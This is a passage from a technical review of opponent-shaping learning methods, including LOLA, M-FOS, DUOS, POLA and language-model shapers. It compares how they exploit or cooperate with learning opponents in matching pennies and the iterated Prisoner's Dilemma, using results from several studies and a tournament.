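M-FOS did best against the naive learner and poorly against almost every other opponent. It had trained against a naive learner with a step size of 0.1, and Lee and colleagues' copy of M-FOS earned about 0.19 from that learner. The tournament's naive learner had a step size of 1, and M-FOS earned 0.47 from it. The matches were scored somewhat differently, but the calculation for memoryless players would suggest a larger gain against a faster learner.

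By contrast, Lee and colleagues' version of SHAPER earned 0.72 in one seat and 0.76 in the other in checks before the tournament, but only 0.13 against the tournament's naive learner, which follows exact gradients. SHAPER had trained against a PPO learner and seems to have learned to exploit that kind of opponent in particular.

LOLA-OM lost to all six opponents, though by only 0.02 to POLA-OM and the naive learner. A 20-round match contains only about five examples of each situation, so LOLA-OM's estimate of its opponent's policy must have been noisy, which may partly explain the losses. These losses should not count against the version of LOLA that sees the opponent's true policy, although M-FOS and *Meta-Value Learning* beat that version as well.

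A fair coin-flipper would have scored zero and finished sixth of eight, ahead of only LOLA-OM and the naive learner. The tournament ranks methods by how well they exploit this particular set of opponents. A clearly negative score shows that a method was not at the equilibrium of playing heads with probability one half, but a positive score does not settle whether it was.

### Training against exploiters

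The first version of DUOS, trained mainly against naive learners and fixed opponents, was easy to exploit. A network that Lee and colleagues trained to beat it won about 69% of rounds, earning an average of 0.376 per round.

They then improved the rule in six rounds of further training. In each round, they froze the rule, trained a new exploiter against it, and added that exploiter to the pool of training opponents. Exploiters made up 30% of the rule's later opponents. The rest were copies of the rule, naive learners with various step sizes, and simple strategies such as always playing heads or copying the opponent.

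Exploitability fell to 0.144, which corresponds to an exploiter winning about 57% of rounds. It fell in all ten runs (five seeds in each of the two seats). DUOS's tournament score rose from 0.029 to 0.073, and it moved from fourth place to second. The final version narrowly beat SHAPER, M-FOS and M-FOS-H, which had all beaten the first version.

An exploitability of 0.144 is still well short of equilibrium. Some of it comes from the start of each lifetime, when the agent has a random policy that the rule has had little time to correct. Lee and colleagues weight early matches heavily, so the first eleven of the 101 policies in a lifetime count for 44% of the measure. DUOS's objective probably accounts for some of the rest. To win against naive learners, the agent has to play one side with probability above one half, which a well-informed opponent can exploit.

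### Language models that learn during play

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these ideas to language models in October 2025. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one model to exploit another while the other learns. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, and training adjusts only a small set of parameters added to each copy.

Both players see a description of the game and the previous round, but the shaper's prompt also contains a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. That count carries over between episodes and serves as a written substitute for SHAPER's memory. The naive player updates after every 20-round episode. The shaper updates only after five episodes and tries to maximise its total reward over all of them, so its training can account for how the opponent changes between episodes.

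Two naive models averaged −0.03 and 0.03 per round against each other, which is indistinguishable from zero. A shaper playing a naive model earned 0.99, and its opponent −0.99. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured this after training, over 100 games for each of five trained pairs. The shaper's score therefore describes the final policies, whereas the M-FOS and DUOS scores are averages over the learning period.

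The shaper matched its opponent in about 99.5% of rounds even though both chose at the same time, so it must have been able to predict nearly every choice. Its winning rounds were split equally between both players showing heads and both showing tails, and the losing model showed heads about half the time, as a random player would.

A player can choose heads and tails equally often and still be completely predictable. Almost every round ended in two heads or two tails, so the losing model almost always chose its next move after one of those two outcomes. If it always switched sides after both, it would alternate between heads and tails, and a shaper that predicted this would win every round. The model could also have played only heads in half of the games and only tails in the other half. The overall shares of heads and tails do not show which pattern it followed.

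Even the losing model's opening move must have been predictable, because if it had opened with a fair coin flip and then followed a fixed pattern, the shaper could have averaged at most 0.95 over 20 rounds.

A model that loses every round doesn't learn to switch, probably in part because it had almost stopped trying the other side of the coin. Each update uses 100 rounds of play, and a model that makes the expected choice 99.5% of the time departs from it only about once every two updates, so it rarely finds out that the other side would have won.

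With the settings that Garcia Segura and colleagues used in their other games, the baseline pairs of naive models in IMP ended at deterministic strategies. The pairs stayed near the equilibrium only after the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth and reduced the weight of another part of the training objective. A slower learner takes longer to drift away from one half, so these changes may have delayed the failure instead of preventing it. An average payoff near zero is not enough to tell which happened.

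Garcia Segura and colleagues checked whether the shaper's longer prompt alone explained its success. They gave one of two naive models a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and it earned −0.05, no better than before. This rules out the longer prompt as the sole explanation, but the shaper also remembered earlier episodes, maximised reward over a longer period, and had a learning rate more than twice its opponent's. The experiment does not show how much each of these differences contributed.

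### How well an untrained model flips a coin

The same experiments give some evidence about how a language model randomises before any training in the game. To create naive opponents with different initial action frequencies, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the words that stood for the two actions. Depending on the labels, the untrained model played the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. The 50% version was the closest they could get to random play by choosing labels.

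A player who chooses heads 75% of the time in every situation has an exploitability of 0.5. The game is the same under any labels, so this bias comes from the model's associations with particular words. A test of whether a language model can randomise should therefore use several pairs of labels and swap which label stands for heads.

The result also depends on how the software picks a word from the model's probabilities. Garcia Segura and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the likelier word even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 75% and 25% become 90% and 10%, and the exploitability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If the software always picks the likeliest word, the model plays deterministically, even when its probabilities are close to one half.

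Opponents that kept learning were no harder to exploit when they started near the 50% equilibrium, although Garcia Segura and colleagues had expected them to be. Shapers earned 0.96 per round from opponents that began at about 75%, and 0.99 from those that began at about 50% or 25%.

### Agents with human-like attitudes to risk

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) matched ordinary reward-maximising learners against agents whose preferences follow prospect theory, a model of human choice. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and misjudge probabilities. In this study, a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

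In this version of matching pennies, a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0. Each match ran for 50,000 steps, with players that remembered either nothing or two rounds. The experiments also varied how the human-like agents set their reference point, which could follow their own past rewards, their opponent's past rewards, or the reward they expected.

In a single round, these preferences give a player no reason to play heads more or less than half the time. Because the player can only win or lose, even one who intensely dislikes losing prefers whichever side is more likely to win. Like an ordinary player, it is indifferent between heads and tails only if the opponent plays each half the time. Waldner and colleagues cite a thesis by Leclerc that also finds an equilibrium at one half for players with these preferences.

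The learning rule is more likely to cause departures from one half. The learners estimate the value of each action and take the better one, randomising only if the two values are within 0.1 of each other. An ordinary learner without memory therefore randomises only when it estimates that its opponent plays heads between 45% and 55% of the time. Within that range, it plays the better side at most about 52% of the time. Outside it, the learner always plays the better side, apart from occasional random exploration.

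One type of human-like agent, the "aware human", knows the payoffs and doesn't learn. It assumes that the opponent will make the best reply to whatever it chooses. In matching pennies it therefore expects to lose with either side, and its rule for breaking ties makes it choose each side with equal probability. Without this rule it would always choose the same side, and any learner could beat it in every round.

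Average reward is a poor way to detect such differences. With these payoffs, a matcher that plays heads 90% of the time earns 0.5 per round against a fair coin-flipper, the same as at equilibrium. If the opponent plays heads 45% of the time, the matcher still earns 0.46. Yet its policy is 40 percentage points from the equilibrium of 50% heads, and an opponent who noticed could hold it to 0.1 per round by always playing tails.

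## What the same learners do in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Naive learners cycle without settling in IMP, but they settle on defection in the IPD. LOLA does better in both games, but some other rules that settle in IMP still defect in the IPD.

### How LOLA reaches tit-for-tat

The table shows how Foerster and colleagues' self-play pairs ended training. With these payoffs, a pair's average return is −2 plus the share of its moves that are cooperative, which gives the last column.

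| Learners | Gradients | Tit-for-tat score | Return per round | Standard deviation | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.14 | 2% |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 0.19 | 94% |
| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 0.00 | 2% |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 0.34 | 83% |

The naive learners' 20% tit-for-tat score probably comes from constant defection rather than partial success at learning tit-for-tat. Two players who always defect both make tit-for-tat's choice in one of the five situations, the round after mutual defection. After a lone defection, only one of them does. LOLA's tit-for-tat score is lower than its share of cooperative moves. Two agents who cooperate from the start rarely reach the situations that follow a defection, so their returns hardly depend on what they would do there.

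In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA's extra term is how much player 1 gains when the opponent cooperates more, multiplied by how much player 1's policy changes the opponent's incentive to cooperate. In a single round, the second factor is zero because the opponent scores 1 point less by cooperating, whatever player 1 does. Two LOLA agents without memory would therefore learn the same way as naive learners and defect. In matching pennies, the extra term can affect learning even without memory, because the opponent's better choice of heads or tails depends on what player 1 is playing now.

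With memory, player 1 can make its next move depend on the opponent's last one. Suppose it cooperates with probability u after the opponent cooperates and v after the opponent defects, while player 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Measured in return per round, the relevant slopes are

Player 2's incentive to cooperate: 2γ(u − v) − 1

Player 1's gain if player 2 cooperates more: 2 − γ(u − v)

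When Player 2 cooperates, it loses 1 point but raises its chance of receiving 2 points in the next round by u − v. It learns to cooperate if u − v is above 1/(2γ), which is about 0.52 at γ = 0.96.

A naive player 1 moves towards or away from that threshold only by accident. Its slope is −γq for u and −γ(1 − q) for v, so it lowers both. LOLA adds 2γh(2 − γ(u − v)) to the slope for u and subtracts the same amount from the slope for v, where h is the look-ahead rate. If u, v and q all start at 0.5 and h is 0.5, the naive slopes are both −0.48, while LOLA's are +1.44 for u and −2.40 for v. LOLA therefore moves player 1 towards tit-for-tat, which cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection.

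If player 2 is also a LOLA agent, it makes the same change. Once both players reciprocate strongly enough, each one's ordinary gradient favours cooperating, including in the first round. Naive learners can also end up cooperating this way, but Cooijmans and colleagues note that they find tit-for-tat only if they start close enough to it. With the usual random starting values, fewer than 5% of these two-number policies have u − v above 0.52.

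### Rules that settle in matching pennies and defect here

In the example above, the look-ahead rule's slope for u is −γ times the predicted value of q, so the slope is never positive. The rule does not count the benefit of changing player 2's incentives, so it lowers both u and v, as a naive learner does.

Letcher and colleagues tested these learners in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96 and a learning rate of 1. Across 300 training runs, LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) mostly learned tit-for-tat and lost close to 1 point per round, which is what each player loses when both cooperate. Naive learners mostly defected, as did pairs using the look-ahead rule, symplectic gradient adjustment, or consensus optimisation, a method developed for two-player zero-sum games.

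The most informative comparison is between symplectic gradient adjustment and full LOLA, because the two rules are identical in matching pennies. In the dilemma, LOLA reaches tit-for-tat, while symplectic gradient adjustment defects. A good result in IMP is therefore not enough to predict whether a rule will reach tit-for-tat or defect in the IPD.

Letcher and colleagues did not run this experiment in IMP, but at their settings the look-ahead rule would probably have spiralled outwards in that game. Lower rates would let it settle in IMP but should not make it cooperate in the IPD, because at low rates it is almost a naive learner. LOLA did learn to cooperate in the IPD, but at a rate that would probably have made it spiral outwards in IMP too.

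The evidence about "win or learn fast" (WoLF) is weaker. WoLF changes how fast a player learns, but not the direction. In a single round of the dilemma, both players' slopes always point towards defection, so two WoLF players end up defecting whatever their learning rates. In the repeated game, permanent defection is still a resting point and the rule does not reward reciprocity, though unequal rates could change which starting policies lead there. Foerster and colleagues included WoLF in their IPD round robin, where LOLA earned the highest average return, but those averages do not show how two WoLF players play against each other.

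With suitable learning rates, the results for two copies of each rule are as follows.

| Rule | In matching pennies | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | Circles and drifts outwards | Defects |
| Look-ahead rule | Settles at one half | Mostly defects |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | Settles at one half | Mostly defects |
| WoLF | Settles at one half | Defects in a single round, probably also in the repeated game |
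| LOLA | Mostly settles at one half | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| SOS | Settles at one half | Mostly tit-for-tat |

An entropy bonus also makes learners settle in IMP. The 2026 exploration study found that the bonus led to cooperation without reciprocity in a dilemma with a shared environment.

### How easily LOLA's cooperation disappears

LOLA's success in the IPD depends on how the policy is represented. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA agents often end in permanent defection when a neural network, rather than a table, produces their five probabilities. They also found that two networks with the same design and identical probabilities, but different weights, had very different policies after a single LOLA update.

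This happens because the size of a gradient step is measured in the parameters, not in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues showed this without a neural network, by changing how the parameters encoded the five log-odds of cooperation. One parameter raised the log-odds by 1 in one situation and lowered them by 2 in the other four. The agents could still represent every policy and calculate exact gradients, but LOLA completely failed to find tit-for-tat.

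IMP would be a poor test for this defect because it has only one equilibrium. A change in how agents store their policies can slow them down or make them diverge in IMP, but it can't lead them to a worse equilibrium. In the IPD, such a change can determine whether they reach cooperation or defection.

Zhao and colleagues designed proximal LOLA (POLA) to remove the dependence on parameters. At each update, a POLA agent looks for the new policy that maximises

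V₁(new policy, opponent's response to it) − β · D(old policy, new policy)

where D measures how much the agent's action probabilities have changed and β sets the penalty for changing them. The predicted response comes from a similar calculation for the opponent. Nothing in this expression refers to the parameters, so two agents that behave identically get the same update, provided that there is a single best solution. Finding the exact solution is usually impractical. The working versions take many small gradient steps towards it, which usually requires many more simulated games than LOLA does.

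Their main experiment varied the benefit of cooperation. Each player receives f/2 for every player who cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself, with f between 1 and 2. At f = 4/3, the payoffs equal those in Foerster and colleagues' game after adding 2 and dividing by 3. A run counted as a success if the pair earned more than 80% of the best possible reward and each agent cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. The second condition excludes agents that cooperate unconditionally.

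After tuning, LOLA with a table succeeded in all 20 runs at every f above 1, but LOLA with a neural network failed at the lower values of f. POLA succeeded with both a table and a network and kept most of its performance with the scrambled parameters.

When the agents could remember the whole game and f was set to 1.33, POLA pairs still cooperated more than LOLA pairs. POLA pairs nearly always cooperated, while LOLA pairs sometimes learned to reciprocate but often defected. Zhao and colleagues then played the trained agents against a fixed program that always defects. The POLA agents defected against it with high probability, so their cooperation depended on whether the other player cooperated.

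Results also vary in the Coin Game, where taking the other player's coins is equivalent to defecting. Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. In Zhao and colleagues' version, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect and then became unstable, though the two results are not directly comparable.

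POLA did less well in Lee and colleagues' tournament. They report each method's self-play return in the IPD on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant to 1 for DUOS. POLA with opponent modelling scored 0.06, below LOLA with opponent modelling at 0.43. A coding error probably doesn't explain the low score, since their exact version of POLA matched the original to nine decimal places. The tournament's 50 matches of 20 rounds may have been too few for POLA to make much progress with its small steps or to learn an accurate model of its opponent.

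### Later methods that did not reproduce

Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce each competing method's published results before admitting it to their tournament, and two later shaping methods failed this check in the IPD. *LOQA* (2024) introduced Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness, which shapes an opponent using estimates of how valuable each action is to that opponent. One of three training runs reproduced the published policy with the paper's settings, and none of three did with the settings in the released code.

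The other method was Advantage Alignment, published in 2025, which also relies on estimates of the opponent's values. Its developers did not release code for their IPD experiment or report its payoffs. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the method on LOQA's code and tested it with two sets of payoffs, and all six runs failed. Missing details could explain the failures, so they are stronger evidence that the published descriptions are incomplete than that the original results were wrong. Three runs per setting is also a small sample. Still, Lee and colleagues had set their criteria for success in advance, and outsiders who want a cooperative learner would face the same difficulty.

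Lee and colleagues had mixed success reproducing COALA-PG, which Alexander Meulemans and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025). COALA-PG trains a sequence model, a network that takes in the history of play, to act well against opponents that learn during that history. Their reconstruction learned to shape naive learners faster than the original had. It did not reproduce the paper's experiment with a mixed pool of opponents, recovering 3.5% of the target effect when the pass mark was 50%.

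They therefore entered a version trained only to shape naive learners. It finished last of nine in the IPD and scored 0.09 in self-play. This result is weak evidence on whether learning-aware policy gradients produce cooperation, because the entrant lacked the mixed training. It had also trained on lifetimes of 20 matches of 10 rounds each, while the tournament used 50 matches of 20 rounds each.

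Marissa Weis and colleagues continued this line of work in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). An in-context agent adapts through its memory of past play, without changing its weights. Lee and colleagues group this method with SHAPER and COALA-PG because in all three the agent acts on its own history and the learning procedure is hidden inside the network. Such an agent does not need access to its opponent's policy or payoffs, which is one of LOLA's least realistic requirements. However, the cause of any cooperation is harder to find, because there is no separate shaping term to switch off.

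### Cooperating with a copy and exploiting a learner

Shaping can lead an opponent to cooperate without the shaper cooperating in return. The next table compares what four methods earn per round against a copy of themselves and against a naive learner. The payoffs differ between studies, so the last column gives the return from mutual defection as a baseline.

| Method | With a copy | From a naive learner | Naive learner's return | Mutual defection |
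|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.04 | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −0.51 | −2.14 | −2 |
| DUOS | 2.93 | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1 |
| ShapeLLM | – | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |

LOLA is the only one of the four that leaves the naive learner better off than mutual defection would. Given the two returns, the naive learner must have cooperated in about 63% of rounds and LOLA in about 55%. Foerster and colleagues point out that LOLA is the better choice against either kind of opponent, since it earns −1.28 instead of −1.99 against a naive learner and −1.04 instead of −1.54 against LOLA. Second-order LOLA gained nothing further, earning −1.17 against a LOLA agent whose own return fell to −1.14.

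M-FOS takes much more from the naive learner, which scores −2.14 in Lu and colleagues' experiment, worse than if it had defected in every round. The returns imply that the naive learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. M-FOS plays something close to tit-for-tat until its opponent is cooperative enough, then keeps switching between defection and a policy close to extortion. The naive learner keeps following its gradient, and no single step takes it to the best response.

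Press and Dyson also showed in 2012 that a fixed memory-one policy can extort an opponent by forcing the two players' returns into a linear relationship that favours the player using it. The opponent's best response is still to cooperate, though most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. Lu and colleagues found a policy of roughly this kind when they trained M-FOS against an opponent that sees M-FOS's next policy and best-responds to it. M-FOS earned −0.71 in that setting. Cooijmans and colleagues report that their meta-value method also learned to extort in the IPD.

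M-FOS's results against LOLA depend on the training algorithm. With a genetic algorithm, M-FOS earned −0.73 and LOLA earned −2.09. With PPO, the two earned −1.03 and −1.02, which is almost full cooperation. Lu and colleagues' main table includes only the first result, because they report whichever algorithm did better for M-FOS. M-FOS had the same objective in both cases, so an experimenter who tried only one algorithm could have concluded that M-FOS exploits LOLA or that it cooperates with LOLA, depending on the algorithm.

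M-FOS also needed special training to earn its −1.01 with a copy of itself. Lu and colleagues first paired each M-FOS agent with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with another M-FOS agent. Lee and colleagues tested M-FOS with and without this gradual schedule. Copies trained only against naive learners scored 0.005 in self-play on their 0-to-1 scale, close to the worst result of any entrant, while copies trained with the gradual schedule earned 2.99 per round out of a possible 3. The M-FOS agent that exploits naive learners and the one that cooperates with its copy are therefore best treated as two different agents.

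DUOS uses one frozen rule both to cooperate with copies of itself and to exploit naive learners. Two copies cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% by the final rounds, and rules from different training runs cooperated with each other in much the same way. When DUOS played a naive learner, both players began by cooperating about half the time, but by the end the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%.

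To check whether DUOS's final policy alone could produce this result, Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with that policy fixed from the start. The naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds, and DUOS's return in the last match fell from 4.39 to 1.37 per round. The exploitation therefore depends on DUOS changing its policy while the opponent learns, as it does in IMP.

DUOS's cooperation with itself is less surprising, because both copies received shared credit in self-play training. The result shows that one rule can learn when to cooperate and when to exploit, but it is not evidence that cooperation emerges when each copy pursues only its own return.

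Language models show the same pattern. Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive models defected against each other and earned 1.00 each. Against a ShapeLLM shaper, which earned 3.96, a naive model earned only 0.10, far less than it would have earned by defecting. The shaper started out cooperative, cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady long enough to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it again. The result was nearly the same whether the opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

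Garcia Segura and colleagues kept the same training procedure but gave the shaper a higher payoff for mutual cooperation than for any other outcome, leaving the naive model's payoffs unchanged. All runs with a shaper then reached mutual cooperation, and the naive model earned 2.86. Pairs of naive learners in this variant still defected. Whether a successful shaper helps or harms its opponent thus depends heavily on the shaper's own rewards, so a test of shaping ability alone would not distinguish the two cases.

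### Whether the two games rank learners alike

Seven methods entered both of Lee and colleagues' tournaments, so their results in the two games can be compared directly. The table ranks these methods by their score in each game, and its last column ranks them by their score against a copy of themselves in the IPD.

| Method | IMP score | IPD score | IPD self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1 | 3 | 3 |
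| DUOS | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| M-FOS-H | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| POLA-OM | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| M-FOS | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| LOLA-OM | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Naive learner | 7 | 7 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the two tournament scores is 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. This is weak evidence of a link, because with seven entrants, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation this high about one time in six.

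The correlation also depends on which methods we include. The IPD scores count matches against two methods that did not play IMP. Without those matches, SHAPER and LOLA-OM swap places in the IPD and the correlation rises to 0.61. If we instead drop the naive learner from the original rankings, the correlation falls to 0.09, because most of the apparent agreement between the games comes from the naive learner finishing last in both.

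Neither tournament score measures cooperation directly. The rank correlation between the IMP score and IPD self-play is only 0.25. LOLA-OM came second in IPD self-play but sixth in IMP, and M-FOS-H came last in IPD self-play but third in IMP.

The two games also reward different things. In IMP, a method can gain only what its opponent loses, so its total score is the same as its total margin of victory. In the IPD, two players who cooperate earn 3 each, so a method that wins a match by 2.10 to 1.30 scores less than one that draws by cooperating. DUOS came first in the IPD although it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings.
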